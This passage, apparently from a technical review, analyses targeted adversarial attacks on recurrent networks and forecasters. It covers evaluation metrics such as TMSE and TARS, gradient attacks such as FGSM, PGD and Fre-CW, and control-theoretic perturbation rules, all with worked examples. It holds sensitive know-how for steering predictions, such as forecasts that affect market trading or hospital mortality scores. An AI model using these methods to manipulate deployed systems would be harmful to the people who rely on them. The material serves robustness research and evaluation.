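Counting the steps that fall within Δ of their targets would separate the two attacks, and it would be the closest equivalent of TASR for a regressor. But the ranking would depend on Δ. At Δ = 0.15, the attack with equal misses succeeds in all eight hours and the other in seven. At Δ = 0.05, the attack with equal misses succeeds in none, while the other still succeeds in seven. A sensible Δ is the largest miss that would still serve the attacker's purpose, which depends on the application.

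A low TMSE means little when the target is too easy to reach. Feng and colleagues use the directional formula with a = 0.1 but apply it to the true future values, so the target, y* + 0.1·|y*|, is very close to the truth. On the ETTh1 dataset, PatchTST's forecasts without an attack had a mean squared error of 0.386 against the target and 0.382 against the truth. On ETTh2, they were slightly closer to the target (0.270) than to the truth (0.274).

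With such a target, an "attack" could score well by improving the forecast. A perfect forecast would miss every target by a tenth of the true value. On standardised data, whose average square is about 1, its TMSE would be around 0.01, far below the 0.271 that the strongest attack achieved on ETTh1. The reductions in the table may therefore come partly from better forecasts, which an attacker who doesn't know the true future values could not produce in this way. Reporting the error of the same attacked forecasts against the true values would show whether they do.

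### Damage is not control

Error against the truth measures how much damage an attack does. TMSE measures how much control the attacker has. The two are related, because the root mean squared error,

RMSE(u, v) = √[(1/L) Σ_t (u_t − v_t)²],

behaves like an ordinary distance. If the target is a distance D from the truth and the attacked output is a distance r from the target, then the error against the truth must lie between D − r and D + r. An attack that gets within 0.05 of a target 0.4 away from the truth therefore causes an error of at least 0.35.

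But a large error is no evidence that an attacker can choose the output. The attacker would get an error of 0.4 by hitting this target exactly, but also by pushing the output 0.4 the other way, which leaves it 0.8 from the target. In *INTARG*, Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) report that their attack on time-series forecasts multiplies the prediction error by up to 2.42 while perturbing fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. This figure measures damage, and the forecasts could have moved in any direction.

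The increase in error against the truth can also understate how well an attack controls the output. In the drowsiness experiment of Meng and colleagues, nearly every estimate rose by the requested 0.2, yet the RMSE against the truth rose only from 0.136 to 0.237. This is roughly the expected result, because if the original errors average out to zero, adding 0.2 to every estimate gives an RMSE of √(0.136² + 0.2²) = 0.24.

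Papers about targeted attacks don't always report the distance to the target. Govindarajulu and colleagues plot the attacked forecasts, so readers can judge by eye whether they moved as the attacker intended, but their numerical results compare the forecasts with the true values. They also use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the errors before and after the attack. They argue that a small gap makes an attack hard to detect. This is a reasonable measure of stealth, but an attack that changed nothing would have a gap of zero, the best possible value, so a small gap is informative only alongside evidence that the output moved towards its target.

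### Bounded error, PRS, DRS and TARS

An attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast, but a score based only on closeness to the target would make the model look robust. Heinrich and colleagues therefore propose one score for closeness to the target, one for damage to the forecast, and a third that combines them. All three range from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), so a successful attack gives a low score.

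The performance robustness score (PRS) depends on how much the error against the truth grows:

PRS = min{exp(1 − RMSE(y', y*) / RMSE(y, y*)), 1}.

The deformation robustness score (DRS) depends on how much closer the output gets to the target:

DRS = min{exp(1 − RMSE(y, y^a) / RMSE(y', y^a)), 1}.

A constant of 10⁻¹⁰ in each denominator prevents division by zero. PRS is 1 if the error doesn't grow, and DRS is 1 if the output gets no closer to the target.

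For semi-targeted attacks, DRS needs a measure of distance to a range. This is the bounded RMSE:

BRMSE(y') = √[(1/L) Σ_t d_t²], where d_t = max{a_t − y'_t, y'_t − b_t, 0}.

Each output contributes d², where d is 0 if the output is inside the range and its distance to the nearest limit if it is outside. With limits of 0.5 and 0.75, an output of 0.6 has d = 0 and an output of 0.9 has d = 0.15. For a range, DRS uses BRMSE in place of both RMSE terms.

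The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) combines PRS and DRS:

TARS_β = (1 + β²) · PRS · DRS / (β² · PRS + DRS).

With β = 1 this is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A larger β gives more weight to DRS.

Suppose that an attack halves the distance to the target from 0.4 to 0.2, while the error against the truth rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Then

DRS = exp(1 − 0.4/0.2) = exp(−1) = 0.37,

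PRS = exp(1 − 0.15/0.10) = exp(−0.5) = 0.61,

TARS₁ = 2 · 0.61 · 0.37 / (0.61 + 0.37) = 0.46.

The distance to the target fell by 0.2, but the error rose by only 0.05. This can happen when the true value lies between the original forecast and the target, because part of the shift then corrects the forecast. Neither PRS nor DRS alone would describe this attack well.

The combined score is harder to interpret, because opposite outcomes can produce the same number. The two further cases below are invented to show this:

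| Case | Distance to target | Error against truth | DRS | PRS | TARS (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Forecast ruined, target missed | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Target nearly reached, forecast improved | 0.40 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 |

The second and third rows both have a TARS of 0.04. In the second row, the attacker has failed and the victim's forecast is useless. In the third, the attacker has nearly succeeded, and the victim's forecast is better than before because the target happens to be close to the truth. TARS alone therefore doesn't measure how far an attacker can steer the network, and DRS or TMSE is needed for that.

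The exponential scale is also arbitrary. If the error grows, or the distance to the target shrinks, by a factor of k, the score is exp(1 − k), which is 0.90 for k = 1.1, 0.37 for k = 2, 0.05 for k = 4 and 0.0001 for k = 10. Most of the scale therefore covers fairly weak attacks, and the scores of the strongest ones all round to zero. Inverting the formula gives k = 1 − ln(score), so a DRS of 0.78, for instance, means the attack removed about a fifth of the distance to the target.

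Heinrich and colleagues allow other error measures in place of RMSE, but the choice greatly affects the scores. With mean squared error, the ratios in the worked example become 4 and 2.25 instead of 2 and 1.5. For the same attack, DRS then falls from 0.37 to 0.05, PRS from 0.61 to 0.29 and TARS from 0.46 to 0.08. Two TARS values are therefore comparable only if they use the same error measure and the same β.

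PRS also puts accurate models at a disadvantage, because it divides by the original error. If an attack raises one model's error from 0.05 to 0.10 and another's from 0.10 to 0.15, the first has a PRS of 0.37 and the second 0.61, even though the first is still more accurate under attack.

When the target is a range and the original forecast already lies within it, the forecast's BRMSE is zero and DRS equals 1, as if the attack had failed. In attacks on a convolutional (not recurrent) network that forecasts wind power for all of Germany, the average DRS was 0.59 and the average PRS only 0.12 when the attacker wanted a low forecast, between 0 and 0.25 of capacity. The scoring rule may explain this result, since wind output is often low and many original forecasts were probably already in that range.

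The average TARS in that experiment was 0.10, but the harmonic mean of the average PRS and DRS, 0.59 and 0.12, is 0.20. The two differ because Heinrich and colleagues calculate TARS for each forecast and then average, so readers cannot reconstruct the average TARS from the average PRS and DRS. A forecast with one high and one low score has a low TARS, and averaging the two scores separately would hide this. Heinrich and colleagues recommend a separate TARS for each target, since a model may resist attacks toward one target but not another.

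Researchers have since used the scores outside forecasting. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses all three, but its DRS measures movement towards a target vector inside the network rather than towards a target output, so it is not comparable with a DRS from a wind power forecast.

### What the attacker wanted the numbers for

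An attacker usually wants predictions close to a target sequence in order to achieve something else, such as a profitable trade or an overloaded power grid. Few studies measure whether the attacker would achieve that goal. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data, such as credit applications. Most measured success by the model's error rate and ignored the real-world objective. One exception, a study of an attack on credit scoring, measured how much money the bank lost.

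Of the 61 attacks reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 58 were on classification. The few regression studies used measures such as the average percentage change in the output, or the "fooling error", which is the average difference between the original and the attacked prediction. Both measure how far the attack moved the output, but not how close it came to a target. The reviewers conclude that evaluation methods for regression are lacking. Their review covers tabular models, not recurrent networks, but TMSE and DRS are also limited as measures of real-world goals, because both give every time step equal weight.

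An electricity trader who wants a false demand forecast could lose more from a miss of 0.1 in an hour with very high prices than from a miss of 0.3 overnight. Weighting each squared miss by that hour's price would make TMSE a better measure of how well the attack serves the trader's aim. A more direct test would be to run the attacked and untouched forecasts through a model of the market and compare the resulting profits.

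## Computing the perturbation with gradients through time

After choosing a target and a loss, an attacker must find a perturbation that lowers the loss. An attacker who knows the network's parameters usually computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. Training uses almost the same calculation to adjust the parameters while the inputs stay fixed.

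### Unrolling the recursion

The chain rule of calculus doesn't apply directly to a loop, and a recurrent network feeds its state back into itself. Papernot and colleagues get round this by unfolding the network, which means writing out one copy of the update for each time step:

h_3 = g(g(g(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3).

The result has no loop, so the chain rule applies.

An input x_s can affect a later output y_t only by changing h_s, which changes h_{s+1}, and so on up to h_t. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all these links:

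∂y_t/∂x_s = (∂y_t/∂h_t) · (∂h_t/∂h_{t-1}) ⋯ (∂h_{s+1}/∂h_s) · (∂h_s/∂x_s).

Each factor ∂h_i/∂h_{i-1} is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how each number in the new state changes with each number in the old one. For the simple network with h_i = tanh(U h_{i-1} + W x_i + b), this matrix equals diag(1 − h_i²) · U, where diag(…) is a matrix with the listed values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

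When the loss covers several outputs, the gradient for x_s is the sum of the contributions from every output at step s or later. Software gets all of these sums in one backward pass. Let v_t be the derivative of the total loss with respect to h_t, and ℓ_t the loss at step t. Starting at the last step, where v has only the first term, the software calculates

v_t = ∂ℓ_t/∂h_t + v_{t+1} · (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t),  ∂ℓ/∂x_t = v_t · (∂h_t/∂x_t).

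In the hourly mortality task, backpropagation through time gives the derivatives with respect to all 3,648 input numbers in one forward and one backward pass.

### A three-step example

An example is the network h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t with output y_t = h_t, initial state h_0 = 0 and inputs (1, 1, 1). The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1 and wants y_3 to be 2.

| Step | Input | State | Effect on y_3 per unit of input | Attacked input | Attacked state |
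|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.925 |

Every Jacobian is 0.5, and x_1 is two steps away from y_3, so x_1 has a sensitivity of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The loss is (y_3 − 2)², or 0.0625 before the attack, and its derivative with respect to y_3 is 2(1.75 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying this derivative by each input's sensitivity gives a gradient of (−0.125, −0.25, −0.5). All three entries are negative, so a small increase in any input lowers the loss.

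A signed step raises each input by the full 0.1. The output rises by 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.175 to 1.925, and the squared error falls to 0.0056. No other perturbation within the bound brings the output closer to 2, because every input has moved as far as the bound allows in the direction that raises the output. Reaching 2 exactly would take a bound of 0.143.

How the attacker should spread the change depends on how they measure its size. These are the smallest perturbations that bring y_3 to 2 under three measures:

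| What the attacker keeps small | Change to x_1 | Change to x_2 | Change to x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Root of the sum of squares | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.190 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If each value has its own bound, even an input with little effect on the output is worth changing, because this doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. Under the other two measures, all changes count toward a shared limit, so the attacker has to concentrate them where the sensitivity is high.

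### Which inputs have influence

With a larger state, the product of Jacobians can grow or shrink. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio analysed this for training in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), where it determines whether a network can learn from distant events. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) restates their condition in terms of the largest singular value of U, the largest factor by which U can lengthen a vector. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if this singular value is 0.9, an upper limit on an input's influence falls by 10 per cent with every step. A value above 1 is necessary for influence to grow, but not sufficient.

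The same recurrent network can amplify a small change at one step and shrink it at another. Suppose h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t) and the inputs are close to zero. While the state is near 0, a small change to it roughly doubles at each step. The state then settles near 0.96 or −0.96, where each step multiplies a small change by about 0.17. A tiny early change can therefore determine which of the two values the state reaches, while the same change a few steps later has almost no effect. Pascanu and colleagues describe the first case as crossing a boundary between basins of attraction. Once the state has settled near 0.96, the small gradient can mislead an attacker, because a big enough push would still move the state to −0.96 and reverse the output.

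Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) derived in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the forget gate largely controls how fast the gradient decays in an LSTM. If the gate stays at 0.95 throughout a 48-hour record, 47 multiplications leave about 9 per cent of the first hour's influence at the end. At 0.8, they leave about 0.003 per cent.

Ismail and colleagues also trained LSTMs on artificial 100-step sequences whose class depended on a block of features at known steps. When the block was between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of sequences correctly, so it must have used those inputs. But the overlap between the block and the gradients was 0.000, compared with 0.019 when the block was in the last 30 steps. This suggests that an attacker who ranks inputs by gradient may overlook some that matter, although the experiment did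 not test an attack.

State-space models have a similar bias. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every A_t is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, as in Mamba, then within one layer the influence of x_s on y_t decays exponentially with the distance between them. The paper also reports tests on classifiers that received images as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Random noise on the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4 to 12.6 per cent, while noise on the first 32 cut it only to 65.8 per cent. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the beginning of the sequence than at the end.

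In a targeted test, Wang and colleagues replaced a quarter or nearly half of an image's pixels with pixels from images of horses and counted how often the classifier labeled the result "horse". On the state-space models, replacing the end of the sequence worked far more often than replacing the beginning. The test used no gradients and changed too many pixels to count as a small perturbation, so it shows where these models are sensitive but not how well a bounded attack would work. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) likewise found that in Mamba language models the tokens at the end of the context have the most influence on the next token.

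Late inputs have this advantage when the target is an output at the end of the sequence. When the attacker has a target at every step, early inputs affect more of the targeted outputs. In the three-step example, raising x_1 by one unit raises the sum of the outputs by 1.75, while raising x_3 by one unit raises it by 1.

### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single change. In its targeted form it is

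x' = x − ε · sign(∇_x ℓ(x, y^a)),

where ℓ(x, y^a) is the loss towards the target and ∇_x its gradient with respect to the input. The minus sign lowers that loss. An untargeted attacker uses a plus sign and the loss on the true answer. Every value moves by exactly ε (unless its derivative is exactly zero), so the result is already within the bound and the attacker has only to keep it within the valid range of the data. The method discards the size of each derivative, so an input with a derivative of 0.000001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 1.

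The step always has full length, so it can overshoot the target. Suppose the target for y_3 in the example is 1.80 instead of 2. The signed step still moves the output from 1.75 to 1.925, and the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0156. On this network, FGSM moves the output further from the target whenever the target is within 0.0875 of the original output, half the distance the step covers.

Govindarajulu and colleagues saw this problem with their LSTM forecasters. They tried to cap share-price forecasts at a threshold during a chosen period, with ε = 0.1. The iterative attacks held the forecasts at the cap, but FGSM pushed them below it. Capping produces many targets close to the original output, since a forecast slightly above the threshold needs only a slight reduction. When the goal required a large shift up or down, all three of their methods performed about equally well at small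 bounds.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient as it goes, so it can turn back after overshooting. Heinrich and colleagues use this targeted form:

1. Start with x' = x.
2. Run the network on x' and calculate the gradient of the loss towards the target.
3. Take a step of length η, smaller than ε: x' ← x' − η · sign(∇ℓ).
4. Project x' back within the bound, by resetting any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value.
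5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Some attackers start from a random point within the bound, but Heinrich and colleagues left this out because it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests. An attacker targeting a classifier can stop as soon as the target label appears. With a regressor, there is no clear stopping point unless the attacker sets an acceptable error, so it makes sense to keep the best x' found so far.

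With a target of 1.80 and η = 0.02, each step moves the example's output by 0.035. The output rises from 1.75 to 1.785, then alternates between 1.82 and 1.785. The best squared error, about 0.0002, is far below FGSM's 0.0156, but the fixed step size prevents the output from getting closer to the target.

"PGD" refers to different updates in different papers. Govindarajulu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues write the update with the gradient itself instead of its sign, and with ε as both the bound and the step length. Such steps get shorter as the output approaches the target, which prevents the alternation, but they also barely change inputs with small derivatives. In the example with a target of 2, the first such step changes the inputs by only 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05. On a long sequence, early inputs might hardly change before the iterations run out, even though the bound would allow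 larger changes.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed Auto-PGD so that nobody has to choose the step size by hand. They wrote it for untargeted attacks on image classifiers. Govindarajulu and colleagues turned it into a targeted attack on regressors by minimising the loss towards the target instead of maximising the loss on the true label:

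1. Take one projected step and keep whichever of the two points, before or after, has the lower loss. Croce and Hein start with a step size of η = 2ε.
2. From the current point x_n, calculate a projected gradient step z. Then move to x_{n+1} = x_n + 0.75(z − x_n) + 0.25(x_n − x_{n-1}) and project again. The last term is momentum, which repeats a quarter of the previous move.
3. Record the new point if its loss is the lowest so far.
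4. At set checkpoints, halve η and return to the best point if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint lowered the loss. Do the same if η didn't change at the last checkpoint and the lowest loss hasn't improved since.
5. When the iterations run out, return the best point.

With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early intervals are long so the attack can explore with large steps before it refines the perturbation. In the example, halving η to 0.01 at an output of 1.785 would move the next output to 1.8025 (ignoring momentum), much closer to 1.80.

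Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers. Using cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. On the LSTMs of Govindarajulu and colleagues, PGD and Auto-PGD produced almost identical forecasts. Those LSTMs read only five time steps with five or seven values each, which may have left little room for a better search to improve the attack. A longer sequence would be a more demanding test of whether Auto-PGD's automatic step size helps against recurrent networks.

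### Choosing inputs from the Jacobian

A gradient of the total loss combines all the outputs, so it doesn't show which input controls which output. Papernot and colleagues calculated the full table of derivatives J[i, j] = ∂y_j/∂x_i, which takes more computation because each output value needs a separate backward pass. To change output j, they look for inputs with a large absolute value in column j and small values in the other columns, so that the rest of the output sequence stays roughly the same. They used the same derivatives to choose replacement words in film reviews.

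For the three-step example the table is:

| Input | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x_2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x_3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker wants to raise y_2 by 0.1 and keep the other outputs the same. The best input to change is x_2, but raising it by 0.1 also raises y_3 by 0.05, so the attacker has to lower x_3 by 0.05 to cancel this. When the network has a long memory, the attacker therefore needs to change later inputs to undo side effects, as well as select inputs by their derivatives. PGD finds these later changes automatically if the loss includes the outputs that should stay the same.

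Papernot and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in a small test on 100 synthetic pairs of ten-step sequences. They designed the data so that each output step correlated strongly with the input one or two steps earlier, so the attacker could expect one or two inputs to dominate each output. The changes they needed fit this design: one altered input came one step before the output it changed, and the other came two steps before. They plotted a single example without giving a success rate or a distance to the target.

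Their rule for the direction of the change also needs a correction. It multiplies the sign of the derivative by the sign of the target value, but it should use the sign of the difference between the target and the current output. In the three-step example, the target of 1.5 for y_3 and the derivatives are all positive, so the rule would raise the inputs and increase the output from 1.75, further from the target.

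### A penalty on the perturbation

FGSM and PGD take the bound as given and get as close to the target as they can. Carlini and Wagner instead look for a small perturbation that reaches the target, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · max{max_{i≠a} Z_i − Z_a, 0}.

Z_i is the network's score for class i before conversion to a probability, and a is the target class. The second term is the margin by which the highest-scoring other class beats the target class. As in Meng and colleagues' version for regressors, this term falls to zero once the attack succeeds, and c sets its weight. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, solving the problem several times.

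The margin could also help when a recurrent network gives one label per step. In the earlier two-step example, summed cross-entropy ranked target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 above 0.55 and 0.51, although only the second pair produces both target labels. The summed margins rank the pairs correctly, at 0.41 for the first and 0 for the second.

Croce and Hein divide a similar margin by a difference between the network's highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. Their targeted version uses the third- and fourth-highest scores, so it needs at least four classes. It would work on a GRU that classifies six activities but not on a two-class mortality model.

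*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty attack on an LSTM that reads 19 measurements an hour for 48 hours, then makes a single prediction of whether the patient will die in hospital. The penalty is λ times the sum of absolute changes, instead of the size of δ. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets every change smaller than λ to zero and reduces the others, so only a few altered entries remain. It stops when the prediction flips.

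The attack made the LSTM predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive. It did this by changing about 3 per cent of the record, or some 27 of its 912 entries, with no change larger than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing predictions of death to survival was harder. Because the model has two classes and one output, these targeted success rates are also untargeted success rates.

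The attack mostly changed recent hours, as expected from the last row of the table of smallest perturbations. Padding may partly explain this. The median record covered 32 hours, and Sun and colleagues padded the beginning of records shorter than 48 hours to reach that length, so the first 16 hours of about half of all records contained no real data. Breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were exceptions and tended to be more susceptible at earlier hours.

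### Adding a loss on frequencies

Gradient attacks can make a smooth signal jagged, because they may push neighbouring time steps in opposite directions. Govindarajulu and colleagues noticed that the perturbations for their LSTMs had distinctive high-frequency components, and that a simple check on the input's frequencies could detect these perturbations. Feng and colleagues' Fre-CW adds a loss on frequencies to a Carlini-Wagner attack on forecasts. They used it against PatchTST and DLinear, neither of which is recurrent.

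The attack splits a series of T values into waves with the discrete Fourier transform,

F_k = Σ_t y_t · exp(−2πi·kt/T),

where t runs from 0 to T − 1, i is the imaginary unit and F_k gives the strength and phase of the wave that completes k cycles over the series. With F(…) for the normalised transform and f for the forecasting model, the loss has two parts:

L_time = ‖δ‖₂ + MSE(f(x + δ), y^a),

L_freq = |F(x + δ) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + δ)) − F(y^a)|,

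L = α · L_freq + (1 − α) · L_time.

The first term of L_freq keeps the perturbed input's frequencies close to those of the original input, and the second brings the forecast's frequencies close to the target's. Feng and colleagues write the second term with the target y^a in their algorithm but with the original forecast f(x) in the running text. They must have intended the algorithm's version, because the other would move the forecast back toward f(x).

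Feng and colleagues chose absolute differences for the frequency loss because strong low frequencies could make a squared loss unstable. Absolute differences also give relatively more weight to weak components, which are usually the high frequencies. A squared frequency loss without normalisation would only repeat the mean squared error, because the Fourier transform preserves the sum of squared differences up to a constant factor.

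They minimised the loss with Adam, a standard optimiser, for up to 100 iterations, and clipped each change to at most 0.25 on normalised data. These are the mean squared distances to the target for PatchTST on three of the six datasets:

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.308 | 0.297 | 0.285 | 0.271 |
| ETTm1 | 0.196 | 0.171 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Electricity | 0.103 | 0.092 | 0.077 | 0.071 |

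Fre-CW brought forecasts closest to the target on every dataset and for both models, but most of its lead over PGD comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack it builds on. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, switching from PGD to Carlini-Wagner reduced the distance to the target by 3 to 29 per cent, and adding the frequency loss reduced it by a further 1 to 8 per cent. Some of the second reduction may come from tuning, since Feng and colleagues chose α from four values and the plain Carlini-Wagner attack has no α. Their targets were also so close to the true values that part of every reduction could come from the forecasts becoming more accurate.

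Fre-CW's advantage doesn't extend to every attack goal. In an untargeted test on ETTh1, it raised PatchTST's mean squared error to only 0.513, while PGD raised it to 0.574. The evidence that Fre-CW is stealthier is a plot of one series, in which its perturbation looks smoother than the plain attack's.

Fre-CW would need no redesign for an LSTM or a GRU, because the Fourier transform is differentiable and its gradient can pass back through the unrolled network like that of any other loss. It is an open question whether the frequency term would help against these networks. A recurrent network with a long memory already averages out rapid changes in its input to some extent, so an attacker may gain little from making them.

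## Steering the hidden state as a control problem

Backpropagation through time needs the complete sequence, because the gradient for an early input depends on everything that follows it. An attacker can instead compute a perturbation using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, by choosing its inputs while it runs. The attacker treats the recurrent network as the system and the perturbation as the input that steers it.

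Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argues that many kinds of attack on machine learning fit this description. For a recurrent network, the terms correspond as follows:

| Control theory | Attack on a recurrent network |
|---|---|
| State | Hidden state h'_t |
| Control input | Perturbation δ_t |
| Constraint on the control input | ‖δ_t‖_∞ ≤ ε |
| Dynamics | h'_t = g(h'_{t-1}, x_t + δ_t) |
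| Running cost (at every step) | Loss towards y^a_t, size of δ_t, or both |
| Terminal cost (at the end) | Loss towards the label of the whole sequence |

Treating an attack as a control problem adds little for images, where the attack has a single step, but more for sequences, where each action changes the state in which the next one takes effect. Zhu warns that stating a problem this way doesn't solve it, because the dynamics of learning systems are usually highly nonlinear. The formulation also requires an objective that sums over time steps, so it doesn't directly suit an attacker who cares only about the largest error at any single step.

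### A feedback rule for the perturbation

Deka and colleagues treat each class as a region of hidden-state space. In their sine-wave classifier, the regions are half-planes. Without an attack, the state moves into the region of the correct class and stays there.

A function V(h) of the hidden state h measures progress toward the true class. It is zero inside the region of that class and positive outside it. For example, if p(h) is the probability that the network assigns to the true class in state h, then V(h) = max(0, 0.9 − p(h))² is zero once the network is at least 90 per cent confident in that class. V normally falls as the network reads the sequence, and the attacker tries to make it rise.

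At step t, the attacker can no longer change h'_{t-1}. For a small perturbation, the effect on V is approximately

V(h'_t) ≈ V(g(h'_{t-1}, x_t)) + ∇V · (∂g/∂x) · δ_t.

The row vector ∇V holds the rate at which V changes with each number in the state, and the matrix ∂g/∂x holds the rate at which each of those numbers changes with each input value. Their product c has one entry per input value. With every change limited to ε, the sum c·δ_t is largest when each change has the same sign as its entry of c:

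δ_t = ε · sign(∇V · ∂g/∂x).

Suppose ∇V = (1, −2) and the two rows of ∂g/∂x are (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3). Then c = (0.3, −0.8), so the attacker raises the first input value by ε and lowers the second by ε. V rises by about 1.1ε.

Deka and colleagues derive the rule in continuous time, replacing the recursion with dh/dt = F(h, x), where F(h, x) = (g(h, x) − h)/Δ and Δ is a small constant. Since ∂F/∂x is ∂g/∂x divided by Δ, the two derivatives have the same signs.

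This form of the attack is untargeted because it only pushes the state away from the true class. A targeted attacker can define a function V_a that measures the distance from the region of the chosen class and reverse the sign: δ_t = −ε · sign(∇V_a · ∂g/∂x). Replacing V_a with another function that rises and falls with it leaves the signs, and therefore the perturbation, unchanged, as long as the gradient isn't zero.

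The rule needs only the current input x_t, the state h'_{t-1} and the network's parameters. The state h'_{t-1} contains everything the network retains from earlier inputs, and the attacker can track it by running a copy of the victim network on the altered inputs. Each step takes the same amount of computation, so total computation grows in proportion to the sequence length.

### Why looking one step ahead can fail

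The feedback rule needs no future inputs because it ignores their effects. In the backward pass of the previous section, the gradient with respect to h_t had two terms: ∂ℓ_t/∂h_t for the current loss and v_{t+1} · (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t) for all later losses. If V_a is the loss at the current step, the rule keeps only the first term and is a single signed step of what Joe and colleagues call the Greedy attack.

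An attack that ignores later losses can move the output in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a network's state stores the last two inputs and its output is y_t = x_t − 2x_{t-1}. An attacker who wants a high final output and follows the feedback rule raises every input by ε, because this raises the current output. But this lowers the final output by ε, since the change is ε − 2ε = −ε. Lowering the second-to-last input by ε and raising the last one by ε would have raised the final output by 3ε.

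Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, found the same kind of failure in a targeted attack on a linear forecaster. The forecaster predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last three readings and is not recurrent. The readings oscillate around zero, and the attacker wants forecasts that oscillate half as widely. The attacker alters the measured process itself, so each change also affects later readings. The attack minimizes the squared distance between forecasts and targets plus a penalty on the size of the changes.

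Over 50 trials, the average cost was 133.9 without an attack, 11.5 with the optimal attack and 1,492 with a greedy one. The newest reading has a weight of only 0.41 in the forecast, so the greedy attacker has to change that reading a lot to correct the next forecast. That change then enters the following forecasts with weights of −0.29 and −0.68, and the attacker has to offset it with an even larger one. With the published coefficients, the readings under the greedy attack grow by about 22 per cent per step.

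Greedy attacks sometimes do almost as well as planned ones. In a second test, Chen and Zhu used a nonlinear model of quarterly growth in the US economy and steered every forecast of the last quarter towards 1 per cent. The greedy attack achieved about 95 per cent of the planned attack's cost reduction. The advantage of planning ahead therefore depends heavily on the system and the target.

### Planning the whole trajectory

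The optimal attack avoids this failure by using a better function V, which control theorists call the value function. V_t(z) is the lowest total cost the attacker can still achieve from step t onwards if the state is now z. Chen and Zhu compute it backwards from the last step. When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, V_t is also quadratic, and the best action is a linear function of the current state. The optimal attack also needs only the current state to choose each action, because the value function already includes future costs.

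This requires the attacker to know in advance how the system will evolve. The linear process follows a known law apart from random noise, but a recurrent network's state also depends on inputs that the attacker may not have seen yet.

When the dynamics are nonlinear, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control. At each step, the attacker plans the next few actions using a linear approximation of the dynamics, carries out only the first, observes the new state and plans again. In the test on economic growth, the attacker planned five steps ahead.

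Deka and colleagues also computed an optimal perturbation for their sine-wave GRU with standard control software. With T as the end of the sequence, the problem is to

minimise −V(h(T)) + ∫ δ(s)ᵀ R δ(s) ds,

where R weights the size of the perturbation against its effect on the final state. They kept each change within the bound by adding ε · tanh(δ) to the input instead of δ.

They compared this attack with the feedback rule on one randomly generated signal, using ε = 0.15. The GRU had originally classified the signal correctly with more than 99.8 per cent confidence. Both attacks made it choose the wrong class with more than 94 per cent confidence, and their perturbations changed sign at about the same times. The feedback rule pushed the output towards the wrong class sooner. Looking ahead had almost no benefit here, but a result from one signal and a GRU with a two-number state is weak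 evidence about larger networks.

### Fixed-point perturbations

The feedback rule treats the effect of a perturbation as proportional to its size, which is only approximately true. Deka and colleagues derive two variants that avoid this approximation. They follow the gap e = h' − h between the attacked and the original state, which obeys

de/dt = A e + B δ.

Here A is the average of ∂F/∂h between the two states, and B is the average of ∂F/∂x between the original and the perturbed input. B therefore depends on δ. To widen the gap, they look for a perturbation that satisfies

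δ = α Bᵀ e,

where α is a small positive number. Such a δ contributes 2α‖Bᵀe‖² to the growth rate of ‖e‖², and this is never negative.

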